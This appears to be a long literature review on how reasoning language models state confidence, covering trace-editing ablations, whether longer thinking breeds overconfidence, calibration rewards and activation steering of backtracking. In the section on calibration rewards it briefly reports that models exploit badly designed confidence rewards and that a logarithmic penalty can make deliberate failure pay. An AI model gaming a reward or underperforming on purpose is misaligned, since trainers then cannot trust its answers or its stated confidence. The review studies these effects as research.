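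Yoon and colleagues estimated the noise in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's scores by drawing five samples of 1,000 questions from each set. The standard deviation of ECE was 0.014 on TriviaQA and 0.021 on NonambigQA, which makes the standard error of a difference at most about 0.020 and 0.030 respectively. The increases in ECE are about five times as large, so they are clearly real, but the changes in AUROC are only about the size of their standard errors. On this baseline, the edit makes the model more overconfident, but there is little evidence that it makes the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

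The version without epistemic markers is the better baseline for isolating the effect of removing backtracking and alternatives, because GPT-4.1 had already removed its hedges. Compared with that baseline, about half of the increase in ECE remains on each dataset, and AUROC falls considerably, by 0.103 on TriviaQA and 0.056 on NonambigQA. The drop in AUROC would be good evidence that non-linear reasoning helps a model rank its answers, but the baseline is too odd to support that conclusion.

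Removing the hedges raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.782 to 0.837. The model now stated either 95% or 65% confidence for almost every answer, and its answers were generally right at 95% but not at 65%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model using only two bands, but using fewer bands can't explain the increase unless the original bands were in the wrong order. Merging two neighbouring bands creates a tie wherever a right and a wrong answer were split between them. If answers in the higher band are right more often, the right answer had the higher confidence in most of these pairs, so merging the bands lowers AUROC.

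The model's confidence seems to have separated correct answers from wrong ones better after GPT-4.1 rewrote its reasoning. GPT-4.1 may have been able to answer many of the questions itself and, without correcting anything, phrased true statements more firmly than false ones. The paper doesn't test this. If so, some of the drop in AUROC from this version to the linear one comes from losing the information GPT-4.1's phrasing added, not from losing the model's own backtracking.

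Other work suggests hedges affect confidence in complicated ways. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) searched reasoning traces for phrases that predict a model's confidence. "Maybe" and "perhaps" predicted higher confidence, while phrases about checking for mistakes predicted lower confidence. The researchers then told models either to avoid or to use the five phrases most associated with high confidence. ECE for a distilled Qwen3 model fell from 0.198 to 0.166 when it avoided the phrases and to 0.167 when it used them, so the improvement can't have come from the phrases. However, these results mostly use the probability of the answer token, not the model's stated confidence.

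### What else did the edit change?

Making a trace linear also makes it one-sided. GPT-4.1 was told to keep only details that directly support the final answer, so it deleted whatever counted against that answer. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) gives an example of a trace that contains such evidence. The question is where Charles Babbage was born, and the trace goes from Cambridge to London, the right answer, and back to Cambridge. A linear edit would delete London, and a person who read only the edited version would have little reason to doubt Cambridge.

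Podolak and Verma's main experiments suggest that most of the useful information about confidence is in the text of the trace. They ran the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on 270 questions and had GPT-4o-mini read each trace, list the candidate answers in it, and estimate how likely the model was to give each one. The more evenly GPT-4o-mini divided its estimate among the candidates, the more likely the model's answer was to be wrong. On the longest traces, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for the model's own stated confidence.

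GPT-4o-mini had not necessarily recovered the model's confidence, however, because the correlation between the two measures was only 0.57 and they often disagreed about particular questions. Podolak and Verma's prompt also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so some traces include phrases like "I'm pretty confident" that would make the model's confidence easier for GPT-4o-mini to estimate.

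Still, if another model can judge an answer this well from the trace alone, deleting the rejected candidates should make any reader overconfident, including the model that wrote the trace. Yoon and colleagues' ablation, like other edits to a finished trace, may therefore show only that the model relies on the text it is given. Even so, the result is a useful warning for anyone who shortens a trace before asking for a confidence estimate.

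Two studies of other settings support the idea that a trace can raise confidence simply by settling on an answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the right answer was 2. The probability of its answer rose sharply as the trace converged on 3, and ended up higher than when the model answered without reasoning. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence is more closely related to whether a model will stand by its answer when it can abstain than to whether the answer is right, including in reasoning models.

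The edit also made the traces shorter, which could raise confidence by itself. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to express higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2026) found that trace length is useful for estimating how confident one should be in an answer. A model that reads a 60-word trace might take its length as a sign that the question was easy.

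However, length probably isn't the whole explanation. If the model was overconfident in every band, its average confidence was about 85% with no trace and 89% with the linear one on TriviaQA, and 82% and 84% on NonambigQA. A short argument for one answer seems to have made the model slightly more confident than no argument. Welch and colleagues also found that longer traces went with lower confidence on average, but they attributed the inflated confidence to convergence on an answer.

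Some of the effect may come from the rewriting itself. In the Order of the Elephant example, the model wrote that it didn't recall any orders with that name from Sweden or Norway, and GPT-4.1 removed the epistemic markers to give "there are no orders named Elephant from those countries". This turned a statement about the limits of the model's memory into a claim about the world, which supports Denmark much more strongly. The researchers checked 100 edits of each kind by hand and accepted 91 of those that removed epistemic markers and all 100 of the linear ones, but a check for faithful content could easily miss a change like this.

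A paraphrase can change a trace even when it is meant to preserve everything. The one that von Recum and colleagues tested removed more than half of the doubt, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model in Yoon and colleagues' ablation, then wrote traces that were 35% shorter on average. Von Recum and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but their result shows why Yoon and colleagues' ablation needs a control in which GPT-4.1 rewrites each trace and keeps all the backtracking, alternatives and hedges. Another useful control would shorten the traces by the same amount while keeping the alternatives.

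### Teaching ordinary models by example

A third experiment involved no editing. Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces, from TriviaQA questions outside the test set, in the prompts of three ordinary models as examples. Each model then wrote its own slow-thinking trace. The first score in each cell is without the examples and the second is with them.

| Model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
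|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 | 0.309 → 0.269 | 0.658 → 0.696 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 | 0.338 → 0.126 | 0.573 → 0.715 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 | 0.326 → 0.279 | 0.670 → 0.759 |

Calibration improved in all 18 comparisons, including those using the Brier score. Accuracy changed by at most three points and fell in three of the six cases, so the improvement didn't come from answering more questions correctly.

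The scores without examples come from prompting the models twice, once for the answer and once for the confidence. The same models mostly did better when a single prompt asked for both. The examples still improved 17 of the 18 results relative to the single-prompt scores, but some gains are much smaller. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE is 0.126 with the examples, compared with 0.246 for the single prompt and 0.338 for two prompts. The one result that got worse is Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA, which falls from 0.720 to 0.696.

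This is in some ways better evidence than the ablation, because the models wrote their own traces and no editor removed the evidence against their answers. But the abstract of the published version overstates the result when it describes the experiment as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains". The examples also demonstrated hedging and longer reasoning, and they may have helped simply by showing the model how to approach a trivia question. The paper doesn't include the obvious control of giving the same models three examples of linear reasoning. If those examples helped as much, the improvement would have little to do with backtracking or alternatives.

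### Has anyone repeated the ablation?

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the trace-editing ablation, so its main result rests on one distilled model and two sets of factual questions. The ablation didn't include RL-trained models or tasks such as mathematics, where removing the behaviours might also change accuracy.

The closest thing to a replication is of the no-trace condition. On Podolak and Verma's factual questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning, close to the 0.689 and 0.618 that Yoon and colleagues found. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, its AUROC rose to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed (51% to 53%). This supports the finding that a trace can improve confidence estimates on questions where it does little for accuracy, but doesn't show which part of the trace is responsible.

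The benefit may also be limited to stated confidence. Welch and colleagues compared an ordinary model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with its reasoning-trained version, and found that the reasoning version's answer-token probabilities were a worse guide to which answers were right. Results for self-reported confidence were mixed. The questions were about images, and a reasoning trace can end with an interpretation of the image that is still doubtful.

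Later papers mostly build on the comparison of six models rather than the ablation. For example, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites the comparison as evidence that reasoning models are well calibrated. It then tests the link between backtracking and confidence in the opposite direction, by changing confidence inside the model and measuring how often the model backtracks.

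In a stricter version of the ablation, the model would write the linear trace itself. Nguyen and colleagues' first-word method is one way to do this, since distilled R1 models often write linear traces when made to begin with "To". On factual questions where the model gives the same answer whether or not its trace begins with "To", neither an editor's wording nor deleted text could explain a difference in stated confidence, although the traces would still differ in length.

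## Does thinking longer improve calibration or breed overconfidence?

Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence became more accurate as a reasoning trace went on, but other researchers have found that models grow more overconfident when they think for longer. These findings conflict partly because the studies define overconfidence differently. The rest of the conflict seems to depend on whether extra thinking can produce new evidence, such as a solution the model had missed, or only repeats the same uncertain recall.

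### Guessing how sure the experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. The scientists who write these reports label many statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. The researchers hid the labels on 300 statements and asked the model to guess them. They scored the labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and called the model overconfident if its average score was higher than the experts'.

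Gemini was 6% overconfident without thinking and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 thinking tokens. In a second test, it had to guess how strongly the International Agency for Research on Cancer had linked substances and other exposures to cancer. Overconfidence rose from 15.6% with no thinking to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

This is not calibration in the sense used so far, because the model's output includes no probability that its own answer is right. Labelling a "medium" statement "high" is a wrong answer, and a model could make that mistake often and still be well calibrated if it assigned each guess a suitably low probability.

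The reported rise also covers only the smallest budgets in a test that went up to 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the early gain could be chance, though the later drop is less likely to be. Unfinished reasoning may be part of the cause. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that Gemini 2.5 models often could not complete their reasoning when the budget was small.

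Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web raised its accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the model lacked information more than thinking time. However, the published reports print each label right after its statement, so the model may sometimes have just looked up the answer.

### More confidence in wrong answers

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration by asking four reasoning models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models often gave confidences above 85% even when their answers were wrong. The researchers then ran two of the models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at low, medium and high reasoning settings on five sets of questions.

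Calibration improved on average with more reasoning, although the abstract says that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". On the science questions in GPQA, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, little changed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models find hard, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

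This study's best-known figures are a rise in ECE of 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, but they cover only the questions that a model got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence.

This figure can rise even when a model's overall calibration improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right at the low setting and states 60% confidence every time, which gives an ECE of 0.10. At the high setting, it corrects 20 of its mistakes and states 70% every time, so its ECE is zero. But on the 30 questions it still gets wrong, ECE rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

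The 7-point rise therefore shows that o3-mini becomes more confident in the mistakes that thinking doesn't correct, which is bad for users because they can't tell which answers are wrong. But it doesn't show that thinking made the model's confidence less reliable overall. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the answers that models gave with 90% to 95% confidence. With more reasoning, models gave more answers in this range, and a smaller share of them were right.

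### Building a case for a first guess

SimpleQA may cause trouble because a model can think about an obscure fact for a long time without learning anything. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions, without access to outside sources. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise, so how often a model answers is a rough measure of its confidence.

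More thinking rarely made the models more accurate, but it often made them answer more questions. On SimpleQA, o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Between low and high effort, the share of all questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer. That share rose by 12 points for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5.

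Two models improved, mainly because they declined to answer more often. With more thinking, the rate of wrong answers from xAI's Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 percentage points. In 93.1% of the cases where it no longer gave a wrong answer, it declined to answer rather than giving the right one.

The traces suggest how confidence can build up without evidence. In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to give the year in which a computer scientist received an honour. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it proposed "maybe in 2005", mentioned checking a CV and a list of names that it could not open, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

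They also found that wrong answers appeared proportionally earlier in longer traces. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b first mentioned its final wrong answer 45.7% of the way through its traces at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But high-effort traces are much longer, and if one is eight times as long, 17.2% of it is about three times as many tokens as 45.7% of the short one. The model may have thought for longer before naming the answer, then spent far longer going over it. That still fits confirmation bias, but it doesn't show that the model settled on an answer sooner.

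Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why accuracy hardly improved. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from anything else. If $A$ is the right answer to such a question, $M$ is the trained model and $Y_t$ is its response after $t$ tokens of thinking, then

$$I(A; Y_t) \le I(A; M)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Thinking can only process what is already in the model. It may still help the model find a fact that it has stored, and the limit doesn't prevent thinking from improving calibration. A model that notices that it remembers three different birthdays for the same person has learned nothing about the right date, but it has a good reason to lower its confidence. The gpt-oss example went wrong because the model invented support for one date instead.

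### Telling a model to think again

Yoon and colleagues also forced models to continue past their normal stopping point by adding "Wait" to finished traces, and found no reliable improvement in calibration. They conclude that the quality of slow thinking matters more than its quantity. This fits their earlier result if the useful checks and alternatives come before the normal stopping point. Zhao and colleagues used the same method on five open-weight models, and only R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer wrong answers, again mostly by declining to answer.

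The added "Wait" may itself also affect confidence. Ozaki and colleagues found that phrases in which "wait" closely followed a mention of the answer were among the best predictors of high confidence. This is only a correlation, and it mostly concerns token probabilities, but it suggests that when a model writes "wait" after an answer, it often goes on to confirm that answer again.

Mei and colleagues tried a more specific instruction. They gave the trace to a fresh copy of the same model, which had to give a new confidence for the original answer without changing it. They used three versions of the prompt:

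- a neutral request to assess the answer, given the trace and the first confidence
- a request to find flaws in the reasoning, given the same material
- a request to find flaws without seeing the first confidence

In one example from Mei and colleagues, a model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It estimated 1961 from recalled details of their careers, with 75% confidence, but the correct answer was 1969. The second copy criticized the estimate for relying on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered the confidence to 20%.

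The neutral prompt slightly raised the average ECE across o3-mini, R1 and Claude. Both prompts that asked the models to find flaws lowered it, especially on SimpleQA, although the third prompt slightly raised it on the easier StrategyQA. Calibration improved for o3-mini and R1 but got worse for Claude, which nearly doubled its share of answers with 90% to 95% confidence.

A prompt to find flaws could lower ECE just by lowering a model's confidence in every answer. Models that are far too confident on SimpleQA would benefit from any reduction in confidence, but a reduction could easily go too far on questions they mostly get right, as may have happened on StrategyQA. Only a higher AUROC would show that the second copy had found the weak answers, and the study doesn't report it.

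### Problems with many answers

The clearest evidence in favour of longer thinking comes from problems where a model can keep finding new answers. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every solution to a problem and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models had to find either every course timetable that satisfied a set of rules or every group of numbers from a list that had a given sum. For example, the numbers 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48 contain five groups that add up to 62, including 14 + 48 and 8 + 16 + 38.

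The researchers compared stated confidence with recall, the share of all valid solutions that the model found. A model that lists two of the five groups has a recall of 40%. If its stated confidence is 90%, it is overconfident by 50 points, even though both of its solutions are right.

They compared ordinary step-by-step answers with the long traces of reasoning models from the same three developers. On the timetables, every ordinary model had an ECE above 78%, and each reasoning model's ECE was at least 18 points lower than its ordinary counterpart's. OpenAI's o4-mini had an ECE below 10%, but the open-weight reasoning models were still badly overconfident. Qwen3-8B found only 10% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 77%. If it was overconfident at every level of stated confidence, its average stated confidence was about 87%.

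Comparing different models can't show that longer thinking was responsible, but Guan and colleagues also stopped the reasoning models after different numbers of reflection rounds. With more rounds, recall rose and confidence fell, which narrowed the gap between them. This makes sense, because each new solution a model finds shows that its previous list was incomplete.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the wording of the prompt. Models had to rate their confidence "in the proposed answer", which could reasonably mean the solutions they had listed rather than the completeness of the list. That reading would inflate ECE for short and long traces alike, so it doesn't explain why more reflection reduced the gap.

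### Results for newer models

Studies from 2026 don't show that longer thinking generally increases overconfidence or generally improves calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions at three effort settings. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high effort. The improvement may partly reflect more correct answers, and the difference between standard and high is too small to mean much.

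In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) had models forecast quantities such as the size of a market shortage. Each forecast was a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows how often the ranges contained it.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
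| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | n/a | 65.0% |

Every model was overconfident at every setting, giving ranges that were too narrow. Even with the benchmark's full 1,000 questions, the standard error of a difference would be about two points, so only Opus 4.5's improvement looks like more than chance. Opus 4.5 also improved on a measure that also penalises needlessly wide ranges, so it didn't just widen its ranges.

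Reasoning effort helped less in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026). Nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, estimated statistics such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More effort widened the ranges but didn't make them contain the true value significantly more often. Comparisons with low effort are also unreliable for some models. At that setting, DeepSeek's model ran out of thinking tokens and gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions, and the ones it did answer were probably easier.

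In most of these tests, accuracy changes along with confidence. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, avoided this by asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two confidence estimates about the same answer. The models predicted whether they would solve a problem, reasoned through it, and then rated their confidence in the answer they had given.

| Model | Questions | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
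|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

On trivia, where working through the question adds little, ECE hardly changed. On mathematics it improved for both models, and Sonnet went from being unable to predict which problems it would get right to doing so fairly well. On logic puzzles the two models changed in opposite directions, so the type of task can't fully explain the results. Sonnet's confidence became worse on both measures, perhaps because its own faulty arguments raised its confidence in wrong answers. The experiment also compares confidence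 before and after solving a problem, and doesn't test longer thinking against shorter.

Token probabilities seem more prone to overconfidence than confidence stated in words. In *ThinkJev* (2026), accuracy rose from 62.7% after 256 thinking tokens to 82.7% after the full trace, but the model's raw confidence rose even faster. The calibration error changed with the length of the trace, so no single correction worked for every length.

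### Why the results differ

Trace length is a poor measure of how a model reasons. A long trace might compare several possible answers or repeatedly defend one, and these should have opposite effects on confidence. The trace-editing ablation partly supports this, since deleting rejected alternatives made the model much more overconfident. A better test would vary length and the number of alternatives separately, for example by comparing long traces that repeat one argument with equally long ones that weigh several answers.

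Extra thinking is most useful when it can produce evidence against the current answer, such as a new timetable or a calculation that gives a different result. Thinking about an obscure fact is less likely to produce such evidence, though Yoon and colleagues still found gains on factual questions as the reasoning progressed. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got about half or more of those questions right, so it may remember enough related facts to test many of its guesses, but it may have nothing relevant to recall on the hardest SimpleQA questions.

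Effect sizes can't be compared across these studies because they score confidence against different things. Lacombe and colleagues compare a model's rating of a claim with the experts' rating. Guan and colleagues compare confidence with the share of solutions found, and Yoon and colleagues compare it with whether one answer is right. A model could easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

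Results also depend on whether researchers set the length or the model chose it. Models think longer about hard questions, which makes long traces look worse than they are and also distorts Behavioral Lift. In *Concise-9B* (2026), a larger token budget raised accuracy by letting more traces finish, but the same model's longer traces were less often right on most benchmarks. In QuantSightBench, the ranges contained the true value about 86% of the time when a model searched for news once and 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to harder questions, not to harm from searching.

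### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The usual reward for right answers doesn't depend on the confidence that a model states, so the model has no reason to state it accurately, and a guess never pays less than "I don't know". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a widely used alternative by Damani and colleagues called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

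$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the model's true chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being correct, $c = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so higher accuracy still increases the reward.

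A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it has no upper limit, and it can reward deliberate failure more than an honest attempt. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem and reports 30% confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or about −0.31. Writing an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, which is better. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average and remains the better choice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

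Other methods also train the confidence a model states before it answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence stated during the reasoning as well as the confidence given with the answer. *CALIBER* (2026) has the model state its confidence before and after thinking. It compares the first estimate with how often the model solves that question over several attempts, and the second with whether the answer it gave this time is correct. This should teach a model to adjust its confidence based on how the reasoning went.

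Researchers disagree about whether calibration training harms reasoning. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that forcing confidence to match correctness can disrupt learning. Its method instead rewards the model for giving higher confidence to partial traces that are more likely to lead to a solution. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training did not reduce accuracy. The trained model had low confidence in most of its remaining errors, and confident errors were less than a tenth as common as before.

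Wang, Luo and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B that a Brier reward doesn't necessarily teach a model to rank its answers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to address this with rewards that depend on the model's confidence across many questions and are based on how many answers a user could accept at a given tolerance for errors. With these rewards, removing the Brier term made little difference and sometimes helped.

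Calibration training may work mainly by improving how a model reports what it already knows. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* found that the training mainly changed the model's last layers, which turn an existing internal signal into a stated confidence. If calibration training does work this way, some overconfidence comes from poor reporting and could be corrected without longer thinking or more backtracking.

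## What happens when backtracking is turned down inside the model?

Steering changes the model's activations while it reasons, whereas banning "wait" limits what the model can write and editing a finished trace changes what it reads. In the main experiments, steering throughout the trace cut its length by roughly 7% to 26% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average. But none of these studies measured whether the models' stated confidence stayed reliable, and there are reasons to think it might not have.

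### How steering works

The steering direction $v$ is usually the difference between a model's average activations with and without a behaviour, as before. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ is the steered activation and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ should make the behaviour more common and a negative $\alpha$ less common.

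Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the average was (3, 1) when the model backtracks and (1, 1) when it doesn't. Then $v$ is (2, 0), and setting $\alpha = -0.5$ subtracts 1 from the first number. This turns (2.5, 4) into (1.5, 4). It also turns (0.2, 4) into (−0.8, 4), even though that activation had almost nothing in the backtracking direction to remove. A gentler method shrinks the first number in proportion to its size. If it keeps 70%, 2.5 becomes 1.75 and 0.2 becomes 0.14.

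Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used a version of the first method on three distilled R1 models. They used traces labelled by GPT-4o to build directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. On 50 new tasks, adding a direction generally made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. They measured only how often each behaviour appeared, not whether the answers were right, and they limited each response to 1,000 tokens.

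If a direction only made "wait" less likely, steering with it would amount to banning the word. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested for this by checking which words its backtracking directions directly made more likely. Directions taken from the base model, before any reasoning training, did not directly raise the probability of backtracking words but still made the reasoning model backtrack. Directions from later layers did raise it, but steered the model less effectively. Steering can therefore act on something other than word choice, at least in earlier layers.

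### A link between backtracking and confidence

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (November 2026) examines what happens just after a model reaches a candidate answer, when it either finishes or keeps reasoning. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues sampled reasoning traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. They then used a language model judge to find each sentence where the reasoning arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped.

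| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Candidate answers per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 6.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 5.7 |

Most traces therefore state the same answer repeatedly, as Kang and colleagues also found. The true number of repeats is probably higher, because the judge missed about a fifth of the candidate answers that the researchers marked by hand in mathematics traces.

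To find a confidence direction, Cheng and colleagues interrupted each trace after a candidate answer and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. They also found a commitment direction by comparing the last candidate answer in each trace with earlier ones.

They tested both directions on 500 candidate answers per model. The first test measured the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or another word that often introduces backtracking, and the second measured stated confidence. In each cell below, the first figure is for steering away from confidence or commitment and the second is for steering towards it.

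| Model | Direction | Chance of a backtracking word (points) | Stated confidence (0–9 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Commitment | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

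The researchers built the confidence direction only from confidence ratings, but it changed the chance of backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did. The commitment direction barely changed stated confidence.

The averages understate this contrast for upward steering, because a model that already rates its confidence at 8 has little room to go up. On average, the commitment direction raised the rating 31% to 59% as much as the confidence direction did. Among the third of answers with the lowest initial confidence, it raised the rating only 22% to 48% as much (by 0.4 to 1.2, compared with 1.9 to 2.5).

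The two directions are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical). So there are at least two ways to turn backtracking down, and one changes stated confidence much more than the other.

Confidence tends to rise over a trace, so the confidence direction might have encoded only how far into the trace the model was. To test this, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence answers at similar positions, and it kept 89% of its effect on backtracking. In Olmo, the confidence direction favoured words like "flawless" over words like "questionable", while the commitment direction mainly discouraged "but", "however" and "therefore", so steering towards commitment may be closer to banning words.

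Making a backtracking word less likely doesn't necessarily make the model stop reasoning. In another test, the researchers steered only the last token of candidate answers that the models had originally followed with a backtracking word. The probability of such a word fell by 48 to 71 points, but the share of traces that finished reasoning within the next 128 tokens rose by only 10 to 26 points. The models often kept reasoning without a marker word, much as they did under NoWait's ban.

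It is also unclear how much models use the confidence direction without steering. In Olmo and Qwen3, activations further along it correlated with finishing rather than continuing (0.49 and 0.64), but in the distilled model the correlation was zero. Reinforcement learning may strengthen the link, since Olmo and Qwen3 were trained with it and the distilled model was not, but three models are too few to tell.

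### Shorter traces and their cost

Cheng and colleagues next steered every token the models wrote after a candidate answer. The table shows the steering strength that worked best for each model and direction. The first two results columns cover only continuations from candidate answers before the last one, while the accuracy column covers all 500 starting points.

| Model | Direction | Further candidate answers | Tokens | Accuracy (points) |
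|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | −6.21 | −1,906 | −0.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | −4.44 | −695 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Confidence | −1.98 | −618 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Commitment | −2.42 | −386 | −0.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | −4.36 | −1,446 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | −6.35 | −1,657 | −0.4 |

On average, steering towards confidence removed 4.18 candidate answers and 1,323 tokens, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The accuracy figures probably understate the effect of steering in the middle of a trace, because about half of the starting points were final answers, where the model was about to stop anyway. Even if the loss is twice as large at the other starting points, it is no bigger than the noise, since continuing the traces again without steering changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.8 points.

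The small average change hides two effects that nearly cancel. Cheng and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model got right in some attempts and wrong in others. Pooling their counts for the three models gives these rates:

| Starting point | Outcome | Not steered | Steered towards confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidate answer | Ends right | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Right candidate answer | Ends wrong | 8.9% | 6.9% |

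Steering made the models more likely to keep their current answer, whether it was right or wrong. If a share $a$ of the current answers is right, steering adds about $2.0a$ percentage points to accuracy by keeping right answers that the model would have changed to wrong ones, and subtracts about $3.2(1-a)$ points by keeping wrong answers that it would have corrected. It raises accuracy only if $a$ is above roughly 62%. This threshold is imprecise because it is based on 24 fewer corrections and 13 fewer changes from right to wrong, but it suggests that steering towards confidence would do more harm on harder questions, where fewer current answers are right.

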